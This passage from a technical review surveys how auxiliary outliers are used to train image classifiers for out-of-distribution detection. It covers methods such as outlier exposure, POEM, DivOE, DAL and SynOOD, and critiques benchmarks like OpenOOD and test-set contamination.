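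Their text experiments had a similar problem, and detection improved significantly after they processed the auxiliary text to look more like the ID text. For a language model that predicts one character at a time, they put the Wikipedia articles into lower case and removed every character that never appeared in the ID text. Without this step, the network could have identified a passage as an outlier from a single capital letter, without learning much about the language itself.

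They also tried hard example mining, which gives more weight to the outliers that the classifier currently handles worst. This improved detection of the hardest test outliers but made detection of noise slightly worse, so outliers further from the normal data were still useful in training. Noise lacks the local patterns of real photographs, and with more weight on difficult photographs, the network is trained less to reject images without those patterns.

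Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared outliers at different distances more directly. They exposed CIFAR-100 classifiers to house numbers from SVHN, to CIFAR-10, or to near-OOD images that they had generated from CIFAR-100. They generated these images using a GAN with two extra objectives, which were that the images had to resemble the training images in a vision network's features and that six classifiers had to disagree about their labels. They discarded images on which the classifiers disagreed too little or too much. In the ImageNet version of these images, patches of familiar objects are jumbled so that the whole is unrecognisable.

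Tiny ImageNet, which none of the classifiers had trained on, supplied the test outliers. The table gives the AUROC for two network designs.

| Auxiliary outliers | ResNet-50 | Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 81.8 |
| SVHN | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Generated near-OOD images | 84.4 | 85.6 |

The generated images gave the best result for both networks. They also helped with outliers that look nothing like CIFAR-100, such as house numbers, where they raised the ResNet-50's AUROC from 81.0% to 87.0%. Exposure to CIFAR-10 raised it only to 83.0%. This somewhat supports Lee and colleagues' hope that low confidence near the ID data would extend to inputs farther away. Classification accuracy fell by a little over half a point in both networks.

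Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the ranking to similarity, but their auxiliary sets also differed in variety. SVHN contains ten digits and CIFAR-10 contains ten classes of object, while the generator was trained on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The generated images could have been better outliers because they were close to the ID data, because they were close to more of it, or both. The advantage of CIFAR-10 over SVHN also varied, from 3.1 points for one network to 0.2 for the other.

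Liznerski and colleagues found evidence for the opposite when they searched for single outliers. Images with colours similar to the normal class were more common among the worst outliers than among the best. When ships were the normal class, the best outliers for the hypersphere classifier were all brownish outdoor photographs. The number of outliers could explain the difference. If the only outlier resembles a normal image, the network has to separate them by some incidental detail, which may be useless or misleading for other images. With thousands of close outliers, no single detail separates them all from the normal images unless they all share one, as the noisy images did.

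### Outliers of a single type

Organisations that already have a few genuine anomalies, such as known cases of fraud, would naturally add them to the training data. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) examined whether this can make a detector worse at finding other anomalies. They compared methods that train on normal data alone with versions of them that also use labelled anomalies. They paired Deep SVDD with the hypersphere classifier and a related method, and an autoencoder with two supervised versions. The data were pictures of clothing, satellite measurements and records of misuse of the mobile radio spectrum.

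Training on the labelled anomalies greatly improved detection of some types of test anomaly and greatly worsened detection of others. Ye and colleagues measure this with the relative scoring bias, the change in the share of anomalies caught when the labelled anomalies are added to training and the false alarm rate is held fixed. A negative value means the labelled anomalies made detection worse.

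Their formula for normally distributed scores shows where the harm can come from. Let normal data have scores with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and let one type of anomaly have scores with mean μₐ and standard deviation σₐ. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector catches this share of that type:

share caught = 1 − Φ[(μ₀ + 1.645σ₀ − μₐ)/σₐ]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Labelled anomalies change the whole scoring function, so they can affect types that were absent from training. A type becomes harder to catch if its own scores fall. It also becomes harder to catch if normal scores spread out, because the threshold then has to rise to keep false alarms at 5%.

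Suppose a fraud detector trained only on legitimate payments gives them a mean score of 0, and gives stolen cards and fake refunds a mean score of 2 each, all with a standard deviation of 1. It catches 64% of each type of fraud. After training with labelled examples of stolen cards, the mean score rises to 4 for stolen cards and drops to 1 for fake refunds. The detector now catches 99% of stolen cards but only 26% of fake refunds. If the two are equally common, the overall share caught falls only from 64% to 63%, so an average would hide the drop for fake refunds.

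In the one-dimensional example, training against outliers around 4 made the detector rate −4 as more normal than the centre of the ID data. This suggests why anomaly scores might fall for a type of outlier missing from training. A one-class method can make the same mistake despite its compact boundary, because it also learns the features it uses to measure distance. If the features that identify stolen cards are enough to lower the loss, the network may stop responding to those that distinguish fake refunds.

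Two results already described look like this effect. After training with house numbers as the only outliers, Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier rejected fewer Tiny ImageNet and LSUN photographs than an ordinary classifier did. With the worst single outlier, the hypersphere classifier scored 43.3% on CIFAR-10, while Deep SVDD, which has the same loss without outliers, scored 64.8%. The training schedules differed, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but training with one bad outlier can evidently give worse results than training with none.

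Checking for such harm is difficult. Ye and colleagues prove how many test examples are enough to estimate the relative scoring bias, and the number rises steeply as anomalies become rarer. If 10% of the examples are anomalies, their formula requires at least five million examples to get an estimate within five percentage points with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer would normally be enough. But the examples must represent the anomalies that will occur in use, and a company that had such a sample could train the detector on it.

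Large, mixed collections reduce the risk because no single type of outlier dominates them, but they are too big to inspect. Liznerski and colleagues see an advantage in small sets because a person can look through a few hundred outliers and remove any that might teach the detector to treat certain groups of people as anomalous. However, a person would have trouble spotting the outliers that harm detection. Even the images that most helped the binary classifier followed no obvious pattern, ranging from greenery to stylised text.

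## Methods that select, extend or generate outliers

If people cannot tell by eye which outliers will help a detector, an algorithm might select better ones or generate missing ones. These methods differ mainly in where they assume the unknown outliers lie. Most assume the important ones lie close to the ID data, in a region that collected outliers cover poorly.

FPR95 here is the percentage of outliers that a detector accepts at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID data.

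### Selecting from a large pool

A classifier soon learns to reject most of a pool of web images, and further training on those images changes it little. NTOM, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, therefore selects hard outliers. It scores a large random sample from the pool with the current classifier, trains on the images that look most like ID data, and repeats the selection with the updated classifier. A variant, ATOM, also trains on images altered slightly to fool the detector.

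The greedy choice relies on the classifier's current boundary between ID data and outliers, which may be wrong. POEM (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) instead maintains a probability distribution over possible boundaries. In each round it draws one boundary from this distribution, selects the outliers closest to that boundary, trains on them and updates the distribution. This procedure, known as Thompson sampling, selects varied outliers while the boundary is uncertain and concentrates on fewer as evidence accumulates.

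Both methods assume that the pool already contains outliers near every important part of the boundary, since they cannot supply a kind of outlier that the pool lacks. They can also make contamination worse, because any unlabelled cats in a CIFAR-10 classifier's pool are among the most ID-like images in it.

The gain from selection seems modest. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports an FPR95 of 34.8% for POEM on CIFAR-100, against 43.1% for OE. But POEM also uses energy training, which achieved 36.3% without POEM's selection, so selection accounts for about 1.5 of the 8.4 points. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports an even smaller gain, with NTOM and POEM always within 1.5 points of plain energy training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100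 and ImageNet.

### Blending images

MixOE blends an ID image with an outlier and blends their training targets in the same proportion. For the cat, dog and truck classifier, a picture that is 70% cat and 30% school bus gets a target of 80% for "cat" and 10% each for "dog" and "truck". The method assumes that unknown outliers lie on the paths between ID data and collected outliers, and that confidence should fall steadily along those paths.

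In Zhu and colleagues' tests, MixOE matched OE on CIFAR-10 (13.6% against 13.8%) but was clearly worse on CIFAR-100 (35.3% against 27.7%) and ImageNet (70.1% against 61.9%). They point out that MixOE was designed for fine-grained problems, where ID classes and outliers closely resemble each other.

Yao and colleagues' diverseMix blends pairs of outliers and leaves the ID images alone. It assumes that a blend of two classes belongs to neither, so that blending adds the new semantic content that lowers their error bound. The steps are:

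1. Score a batch of outliers with the current classifier.
2. Pair them at random, and convert each pair's scores into two shares that sum to 1, with the larger share for the more ID-like image.
3. Draw the blending proportion from a beta distribution whose mean equals those shares.
4. Train on the blends as outliers.

If the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, the more ID-like image contributes 80% of the blend on average. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 16.3% without blending, 12.6% with random proportions and 8.5% with diverseMix.

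These gains don't establish that new semantic content is responsible. CutMix also combines two subjects, by pasting part of one image into another, but it barely helped (16.0%). Noise, colour changes and erased patches, which leave an outlier's subject the same, all made CIFAR-100 results worse than no change, which fits that explanation but doesn't settle it. Blended images also look like double exposures, which a deployed classifier will rarely receive.

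Yao and colleagues provide better evidence that variety matters in a separate experiment. Detection stayed fairly stable when they cut the number of auxiliary images and kept all 1,000 classes, but it worsened significantly for every method when they cut the number of classes and kept the number of images fixed.

On a 200-class version of ImageNet, with the other 800 classes as auxiliary outliers, diverseMix improved far-OOD but not near-OOD detection. Its far-OOD FPR95 was 48.6%, against 55.0% for OE and 54.5% for a classifier trained without outliers. On near-OOD data, its FPR95 was 59.8%, against 59.1% for OE.

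### Moving outliers towards the ID data

DivOE, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, changes the pixels of real outliers. It takes part of each outlier batch (half, in one of their experiments) and repeats this step for each image x:

x ← Π[x + α × sign(gradient of L_OE with respect to x)]

The sign function moves every pixel value by the same small amount α, in the direction that raises the outlier loss. Π keeps the total change to each value within a limit ε. Since the outlier loss is high when the classifier is confident, raising it makes the classifier respond to the altered image more as it would to ID data. Training then applies the usual OE loss to both the altered and unaltered outliers.

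DivOE is based on the assumption that collected outliers stop short of the boundary, and that the unknown outliers that matter lie between the two. It lowered FPR95 from 13.8% to 11.7% on CIFAR-10, from 27.7% to 24.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.9% to 60.1% on ImageNet. Adding it to six existing training methods also improved all six on both CIFAR datasets.

DivOE's gains depend on keeping the alterations moderate. Altering the whole batch could make detection worse than altering part of it, and with a large ε the benefit could disappear. Zhu and colleagues note that even strong alterations leave the subject of a picture recognisable. This keeps the outliers from turning into ID images, but it also means that DivOE does not add new subjects. It can teach a classifier to reject a wider range of inputs around each collected outlier.

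### Training on the worst nearby distribution

Distributional-augmented OOD learning (DAL), by Wang, Fang and colleagues, applies a similar idea to whole distributions. It measures the gap between auxiliary and test outliers by the Wasserstein distance W, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The training objective is to minimise

average of L(f(x), y) over ID data + α × max over D′ of [average of L_OE(f(x′)) over D′]

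where D′ ranges over all distributions with W(D′, D_aux) ≤ ρ, and D_aux is the distribution of auxiliary outliers. Ordinary OE corresponds to ρ = 0. With a positive ρ, the classifier has to do well on the worst distribution within that distance.

The guarantee concerns the risk, which is the average ID loss plus α times the average outlier loss on the unseen test outliers. With high probability,

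risk ≤ lowest achievable value of the objective + αL × max{W(D_test, D_aux) − ρ, 0} + sampling error

where L here limits how fast the outlier loss can change as the input changes. The middle term is the price of using the wrong outliers, and it vanishes once ρ is at least the distance to the test outliers. However, the first term rises with ρ, because the classifier has to cope with worse distributions.

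This trade-off can be severe. In the one-dimensional example, the auxiliary outliers are centred on 4 and the ID data on 0, both with variance 1. If the test outliers have the same spread and lie around −4, they are a distance of 8 from the auxiliary ones, so ρ has to be 8 to remove the middle term. The ID data are only 4 away, so the set of distributions then includes the ID distribution, and the model is trained to give both correct labels and low confidence on the same inputs. The conflict starts at much smaller ρ, because W is an average. With ρ = 1, the worst distribution can place a quarter of the outliers on top of the ID data.

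Wang, Fang and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and choose ρ using held-out ID data and auxiliary outliers, neither of which shows how far away the unknown outliers are.

No computer can search every distribution within a distance ρ, but a duality theorem reduces the problem to moving one outlier at a time. For each auxiliary outlier, DAL adds a shift p to the feature vector and takes ten gradient steps to increase

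outlier loss − γ × (sum of the absolute values in p)

Here γ is the penalty on moving features. DAL raises it when the average shift exceeds ρ and lowers it otherwise, then trains the network on the shifted features. Working with features takes little compute, but training changes the features and therefore the distances between them, so the theorem doesn't describe the practical algorithm exactly.

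DAL reduced FPR95 from 4.7% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.1% to 29.7% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 improvement varied by test set, with FPR95 falling from 46.7% to 19.4% on house numbers but only from 54.3% to 49.4% on Places365 scenes. When CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 supplied the test outliers, FPR95 fell from 29.4% to 25.5%, while AUROC hardly changed (94.2% to 94.3%).

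### Comparisons that disagree

Three of these papers tested several of the same methods. The table gives the FPR95 on CIFAR-10, followed by the FPR95 on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Zhu and colleagues | Wang, Fang and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 13.8 / 27.7 | 4.7 / 43.1 | 9.7 / 19.5 |
| Energy training | 18.2 / 27.9 | 3.5 / 36.3 | 4.6 / 19.3 |
| NTOM (or ATOM) | 17.8 / 27.6 | 2.8 / 37.8 | 4.0 / 18.8 |
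| POEM | 17.8 / 26.5 | 2.8 / 34.8 | 2.5 / 15.1 |
| MixOE | 13.6 / 35.3 | – | 14.5 / 27.7 |
| DivOE | 11.7 / 24.8 | – | 11.4 / 18.9 |
| DAL | – | 2.7 / 29.7 | – |
| diverseMix | – | – | 1.9 / 8.5 |

Each paper's own method performed best, but the ranking of the other methods varied between papers. POEM was worse than OE on CIFAR-10 in one paper and better in the other two. DivOE beat OE on CIFAR-10 in the paper that introduced it, but did worse than OE in Yao and colleagues' tests.

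OE's results vary by a factor of two or three between papers, which is more than most of the improvements other methods report over it. The auxiliary outliers were Tiny ImageNet in the first column, 80 Million Tiny Images in the second and downscaled ImageNet images in the third. The test sets also differed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the auxiliary outliers. But it suggests that developers can't count on a published gain of two or three points holding on different data.

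Some of OE's advantage over post-hoc detectors on ImageNet may come from a better classifier rather than from the outliers. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the classifier fine-tuned with OE labelled 75.9% of ID images correctly, compared with 68.7% for the ordinary classifier.

### Outliers made from features

If collected outliers are always incomplete, another option is to construct outliers from the ID data. VOS (Du and colleagues, 2022) fits a normal distribution to the features of each ID class, samples points from its low-density outer regions, and trains the classifier to separate those points from real ID features. This approach relies on the assumption that unknown outliers have features just outside the ID clusters.

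In later papers, VOS rarely beat the energy score on an ordinary classifier, which needs no outliers of any kind. VOS had a worse FPR95 in five of six comparisons across three papers, and was one point better in the sixth. On CIFAR-10, for example, Zhu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.3% for VOS, 32.8% for the energy score and 13.8% for OE.

A likely reason is that artificial feature vectors can only recombine features the network already computes. If the network hasn't learned any features that distinguish dogs from cats, it gives both similar feature vectors. Training on points sampled around the cat cluster won't necessarily make it learn to distinguish them.

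Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, also make outliers from features, but look between the classes. They rely on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training: the features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and the class means lie at equal distances m from a common centre, spread as far apart as possible. For a mixture of two class means in proportions t and 1 − t, the distance from the centre is

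m × √[1 − 2t(1 − t)(1 + 1/(K − 1))]

Mixtures of classes lie closer to the centre than the classes themselves. With ten classes, an equal mixture of two is two thirds as far from the centre. BootOOD trains the classifier until neural collapse appears, mixes features from different classes, and trains an extra output that assigns the mixtures to several shells inside the in-distribution radius. After training, it discards that output and detects outliers with an existing score.

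On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, BootOOD had an AUROC of 92.4%, compared with 90.7% for a nearest-neighbour detector. For CIFAR-100, it had 83.1%, compared with 81.6% for a detector based on the largest logit. Wang, Qin and colleagues also claim to beat OE on CIFAR-100, but OE scores 88.3% on that dataset in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

The choice of score is a weakness. The CIFAR-10 result uses the length of the feature vector, which the method trains. On CIFAR-100 the same score had an AUROC of 43.1%, worse than guessing, so the reported AUROC of 83.1% is based on the entropy of the class probabilities instead. Wang, Qin and colleagues say they chose the best score for each dataset using ID data alone, but ID data cannot show how well a score detects outliers.

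### Outliers made by image generators

Generating whole images avoids the limits of a fixed set of features, because the network processes the images from the pixels up and can learn new features from them. Dream-OOD learns a space of image features tied to the class names. It samples low-likelihood points in that space and uses an image generator to turn them into auxiliary outlier images. Like VOS, it assumes that useful outliers lie at the edge of the ID classes.

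SynOOD, from Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, starts from actual ID photographs:

1. A language model that can process images lists everything in the photograph except its main subject. For a panda, the list might be bamboo, leaves, tourists and a railing.
2. An image generator redraws the photograph with that list as its prompt, so the background elements gradually replace the panda.
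3. An ordinary ImageNet classifier computes the energy score of the new picture, and the gradient of that score adjusts the random noise from which the generator started. Three such rounds are enough.

The resulting image keeps the setting and colours of the original but changes its subject. In one case, a picture of lipsticks became a picture of flowers in the same arrangement. The method assumes that the unknown outliers that are hardest to detect share their surroundings with in-distribution images.

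Li, Jiang and colleagues use these pictures to adapt NegLabel, a detector built on CLIP. NegLabel compares an image with the names of the ID classes and with about 11,000 negative labels, which are dictionary words for other things. Its score is

S(x) = sim(x, ID labels) / [sim(x, ID labels) + sim(x, negative labels)]

where sim adds up the image's similarities to all the labels in a set. SynOOD matches each synthetic picture to a negative label and trains a small layer on top of CLIP's image features. It also adjusts about half the negative labels' features, to bring them closer to the synthetic pictures.

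With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, average FPR95 fell from 25.4% for NegLabel to 14.3%. Almost all of the drop came from two of the four test sets, Places (35.6% to 12.1%) and Textures (43.6% to 22.9%). On SUN, FPR95 stayed at 20.5%, which is puzzling because SUN and Places both contain scenes.

SynOOD's "near-boundary" images also improved near-OOD detection less than the term suggests. On OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, AUROC rose from 75.5% to 77.6%, still below the 79% to 82% of four methods trained on ImageNet without CLIP. Far-OOD AUROC rose to 96.2%, slightly above the best of those four. Images close to the boundary of the classifier that guided the generator may not be close to the outliers that people put in a near-OOD test.

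### Unlabelled data from deployment

A classifier in use already receives real outliers, unlabelled and mixed with in-distribution data. Training on this mixture removes the need to guess where unknown outliers lie, provided that future outliers resemble those already arriving. However, the outliers are difficult to separate from the in-distribution data.

WOODS (Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2022) avoids deciding which individual inputs are outliers. It trains a detector to flag as much of the mixture as possible, on condition that it flags no more than a fixed share of the labelled ID data, say 5%, and still classifies those data well. If outliers make up a share π of the mixture, then

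share flagged = (1 − π) × 5% + π × share of outliers caught

If outliers make up a fraction π = 10% of the mixture, a detector that catches 75% of them flags 12% of the mixture. Because the false alarm rate is fixed, the detector can flag more of the mixture only by catching more outliers. This holds only if the ID part of the mixture resembles the training data. If a new camera changes how ordinary images look, training also pushes the detector to flag those images.

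Taylor outlier exposure weakens the loss instead, so that ID images hidden among the outliers do less damage. It rewrites each logarithm in the outlier loss as a series,

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

and keeps only the first few terms. For the classifier that was 98% sure a school bus was a truck, the full loss was 3.08, compared with 1.10 for an even output. With two terms, the values are 0.99 and 0.89. The even output is still best, but the penalty for confidence is far smaller, so a genuine truck in the pool barely affects training. Unfortunately, neither does a real outlier that the classifier is confident about.

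Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort the mixture explicitly. After 30 epochs of training on labelled data, they set two thresholds from the labelled images' energy scores. An unlabelled image that looks more like ID data than 90% of the labelled images joins the ID set, with the classifier's own prediction as its label. One that looks less like ID data than 70% of them (90% for CIFAR-100) joins the outliers. Training ignores the images in between. The method repeats the sorting every epoch, then retrains the classifier with the final selection.

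Sample assignment had an FPR95 of 13.1% with CIFAR-10 as the labelled data and Tiny ImageNet as the mixture, compared with 22.8% for ET-OOD, the best earlier method for this setting. Plain OE, which treats the whole contaminated mixture as outliers, had 50.5%, which was worse than the 46.0% from ordinary training without outliers. Sample assignment's FPR95 was 20.5% without the step that discards doubtful images. On CIFAR-100, sample assignment had 60.4% and ET-OOD 76.9%.

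The selected outliers can include ID images. If ID images in the mixture score like the labelled ones, 30% of them fall below the lower CIFAR-10 threshold and become training outliers, while only 10% join the ID set. This does little harm when the mixture is mostly outliers, as it is with Tiny ImageNet, but deployment data usually consist mostly of ID inputs. The method is also sensitive to the choice of thresholds. Peng and colleagues used the best of 27 pairs, and another pair they tried gave an FPR95 of 87.4%. The mixture did not come from a deployed system, and Tiny ImageNet also supplied one of the six test sets.

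### Pretrained models and named outliers

A model pretrained on a very broad collection may need only a few example outliers to learn what to reject. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave pretrained networks a few images from each outlier class, sometimes only one, and detection improved further. The test outliers came from the same classes, so the experiment shows how quickly a pretrained network learns a known type of outlier but doesn't test whether it generalises to an unknown one.

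They also tried CLIP with only the names of the outlier classes. Li, Jiang and colleagues credit them as the first to use such names for detection. This approach needs no outlier images, but the user still has to know which outliers are likely.

*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives a language model the names of the ID classes and prompts it to suggest others that look similar, such as "fox" and "wolf" for a cat-or-dog classifier. CLIP compares each image with both lists, and a good match with a suggested name lowers the confidence that the image is ID. This assumes that unknown outliers have ordinary names and that a language model would suggest them. A scratched screw or a corrupted image is harder to anticipate. NegLabel takes its words from a dictionary instead, which gives it a much broader list.

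Adding negative labels, the names of classes outside the ID set, can improve detection a great deal. On the four ImageNet test sets that Li, Jiang and colleagues used, MCM, a CLIP detector that uses only the ID class names, had an FPR95 of 43.9%. A detector that also used negative labels had an FPR95 of 25.4%. Neither detector was trained on outlier images.

The success of names suggests that broad pretraining is itself, at least in part, a form of outlier exposure. The word "fox" helps only because CLIP has already learned from captioned pictures what foxes look like. CLIP's poor result on handwritten digits in Liznerski and colleagues' experiments also fits this view, if its pretraining collection contained few such images.

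However, CLIP was not pretrained to treat foxes as outliers or to give them low confidence, and without that training, its exposure to many kinds of image was not enough to make it the best on these tests. MCM's FPR95 was 43.9%, worse than the 39.9% that the energy score achieved on a network trained only on ImageNet. On OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, MCM's AUROC was 59.9%, and even NegLabel's 75.5% was below that of the four methods trained on ImageNet without CLIP.

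Pretraining seems to supply features that can separate many kinds of outlier, while the names or example images indicate which differences the detector should use. As in Liznerski and colleagues' tests of CLIP, the model had probably seen similar outliers during pretraining, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method works on types that are new to the model.

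## Independent benchmarks and altered inputs

Most of the comparisons so far come from researchers testing their own methods. Researchers who test many methods under one protocol have less reason to favour any of them. Several have also found faults in the tests, some of which make detectors look better than they are and some worse.

### A third dataset

In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) asked how much a detector's accuracy depends on the outliers its developers used to set it up. Every detector needs at least a threshold, which developers often choose using sample outliers. Suppose a classifier gives most ID photographs a confidence above 0.9, random noise about 0.3 and unfamiliar photographs about 0.8. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 separates most ID photographs from the noise, so a developer who tests only on noise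 might choose 0.6. The detector would then miss nearly all the unfamiliar photographs.

Their protocol, OD-test, uses three datasets to expose this kind of failure:

1. Train the method on a source dataset, which serves as the ID data.
2. Use held-out source images and a second dataset to fit whatever the detector still needs, which may be a single threshold or a whole network.
3. Measure accuracy on fresh source images and a third dataset, with the two groups weighted equally.

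Shafaei and colleagues used seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to 96 × 96 pixel photographs, and two kinds of noise. They averaged each method's accuracy over all 308 compatible combinations of three of these sources. For comparison, they also ran 46 ordinary tests that used the same outliers to fit and evaluate each method.

Accuracy dropped most for a network trained directly to separate the source images from the second dataset. It was almost perfect on those two, but its average accuracy with a third dataset was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. If it still accepted nearly all the source images, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers.

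The methods with the most freedom to adapt to the second dataset generally had the most inflated results in the ordinary tests. ODIN, which has only a few settings to adjust, did best on the larger images, but every method averaged only 60% to 78% on them. Most methods also did much worse with CIFAR-100 as the source than with CIFAR-10. The two datasets have the same image size and number of images, so the greater variety of the ID data seems to have made the task harder.

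Shafaei and colleagues did not test OE. The most similar method in their study was the network that fell to 68%, but it was trained on a single, often narrow, dataset of outliers. The binary detector in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which was trained on nearly nine million varied photographs, accepted 19.6% of unseen outliers while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images, an accuracy of about 88% with equal numbers of each. The test sets differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is consistent with Shafaei and colleagues' advice that developers train detectors on the most varied outliers they can get.

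OD-test is stricter than most later benchmarks in that it tests a fixed threshold on new outliers. A benchmark that reports only AUROC doesn't fix a threshold, so it can't be used to check whether one fails on new outliers.

### Separating the categories

OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, covers about 40 methods and uses separate categories for auxiliary, validation and test outliers. In the first version, some categories appeared among both the auxiliary and the test outliers.

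Zhang and colleagues built a clean auxiliary set for the CIFAR classifiers from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They removed the 200 classes that make up Tiny ImageNet, one of the test sets, and used WordNet to find and remove another 203 related to the CIFAR classes. The remaining 597 classes form TIN-597. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, the other 800 serve as auxiliary outliers. Methods with adjustable settings may tune them on a separate validation set, which for CIFAR consists of 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories left out of the test.

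The table gives the average AUROC over three training runs, for MSP on an ordinary classifier and for OE.

| ID data | Test outliers | MSP | OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 88.03 | 94.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 90.73 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 80.27 | 88.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 77.76 | 81.41 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near-OOD | 83.34 | 84.84 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far-OOD | 90.13 | 89.02 |

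OE had the highest near-OOD AUROC in the main comparison on all three datasets, and classification accuracy fell by only about half a point. The CIFAR-10 result seems repeatable. When Wang and colleagues tested BootOOD under the same protocol, they listed OE at 94.1% on near-OOD data and 95.7% on far-OOD data.

OE does less well on far-OOD data. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm, which trains on normalised logits and needs no outliers, scored 96.7%. On CIFAR-100, a trained variant of ODIN scored 85.7%, over four points more than OE. On ImageNet, OE made far-OOD detection slightly worse, while ASH, which prunes the network's features without retraining it, scored 93.9%.

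RegMixup, which trains on blends of ID images and uses no outliers, achieved much of the small near-OOD gain on ImageNet. It had a near-OOD AUROC of 84.1% with plain MSP and raised classification accuracy by nearly a percentage point. Training on auxiliary outliers did not always improve detection. Two other methods that use them, MCD and UDG, had near-OOD AUROCs of 77.1% and 78.0% on CIFAR-100, both lower than MSP's.

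### Where the CIFAR gains come from

Zhang and colleagues conclude that auxiliary outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. They attribute OE's success on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet. The two share no classes, but both consist of ImageNet photographs.

The near-OOD figure for CIFAR-100 is the average of the AUROCs on Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so the two sum to 176.6. If the classifier detected Tiny ImageNet perfectly, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 would be 76.6%. In the 2018 experiments, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 75.7% with OE, only 0.3 points higher than without it. The benchmark result is therefore what one would expect if OE taught the classifier to detect ImageNet photographs but hardly improved its detection of CIFAR-10, although the average alone would also allow a more even split.

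For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the gains on the two near-OOD sets add up to 13.6 points. OE improved detection of CIFAR-100 by 5.4 points in 2018. A similar gain here would mean a gain of about eight points on Tiny ImageNet, so the shared source probably explains less of the improvement in this case.

Training and test outliers can share clues even when they have no classes in common. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, whereas TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet come from another collection, whose original photographs were larger. A network may be able to tell the collections apart by how their images were framed or shrunk, and training on TIN-597 rewards it for doing so. This shortcut was not available in the 2018 CIFAR experiments, because the auxiliary outliers and the ID data came from the same collection.

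The shortcut is also unavailable in the ImageNet experiment, because the ID data and the auxiliary outliers are both ImageNet photographs. OE gained only 1.5 points on near-OOD data there. The missing shortcut is only one possible reason for the smaller gain, because this experiment also has larger images and more classes.

### The missing ImageNet-1K result

Zhang and colleagues did not run OE with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID data. They found it hard to assemble auxiliary outliers that didn't overlap with the test outliers, and no method that trains on outliers had shown success on that dataset. ImageNet-21K is the obvious source of auxiliary outliers, but SSB-hard, one of the benchmark's near-OOD test sets, takes 980 categories from it.

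Later papers report results for OE on ImageNet-1K. Tests by Shen and colleagues show that OE can be applied at that scale, but it accepted 61.9% of outliers as normal. Zhu and colleagues list the same figure, so both may come from a single run.

### Familiar objects among the test outliers

Part of the difficulty on ImageNet comes from the test sets. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, define an outlier for ImageNet-1K as an image with no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and left out the unclear cases.

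| Test set | Images that contain an ImageNet-1K object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some whole categories overlapped with ImageNet classes. Places, for example, includes hayfields, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. Other images contained ImageNet objects by accident, such as a zebra among the "striped" textures or oranges behind a flying fox.

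Such images limit the scores a detector can reach. Suppose a detector ranks every true outlier correctly and treats the mislabelled images exactly as it treats ID data. On Places, where 40.5% of the images are true outliers, it would correctly rank every pairing of a true outlier with an ID image and half the pairings of a mislabelled image with an ID image, so its AUROC would be about 70%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID data, it would accept about 57% of the Places test set.

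Contamination also penalises better classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer, a strong type of image classifier, recognised the pole with high confidence, which the usual scoring counts as an error. A weaker network missed the pole, and its low confidence was scored as a correct outlier detection. On the Species test set, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent misses were images containing an ImageNet object.

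A very good score on these test sets can therefore be a bad sign. SynOOD accepted only 12.1% of Places images in the ImageNet tests described earlier. If these images came from the same selection, nearly half the test set consisted of images that SynOOD rejected even though they contained something from an ImageNet class.

To replace such data, Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked each image themselves. OpenOOD v1.5 uses NINCO as a near-OOD test set. Bitterwolf and colleagues also made simple synthetic images of the kind a broken camera might produce. Many detectors had trouble with these, especially some that do well on natural photographs.

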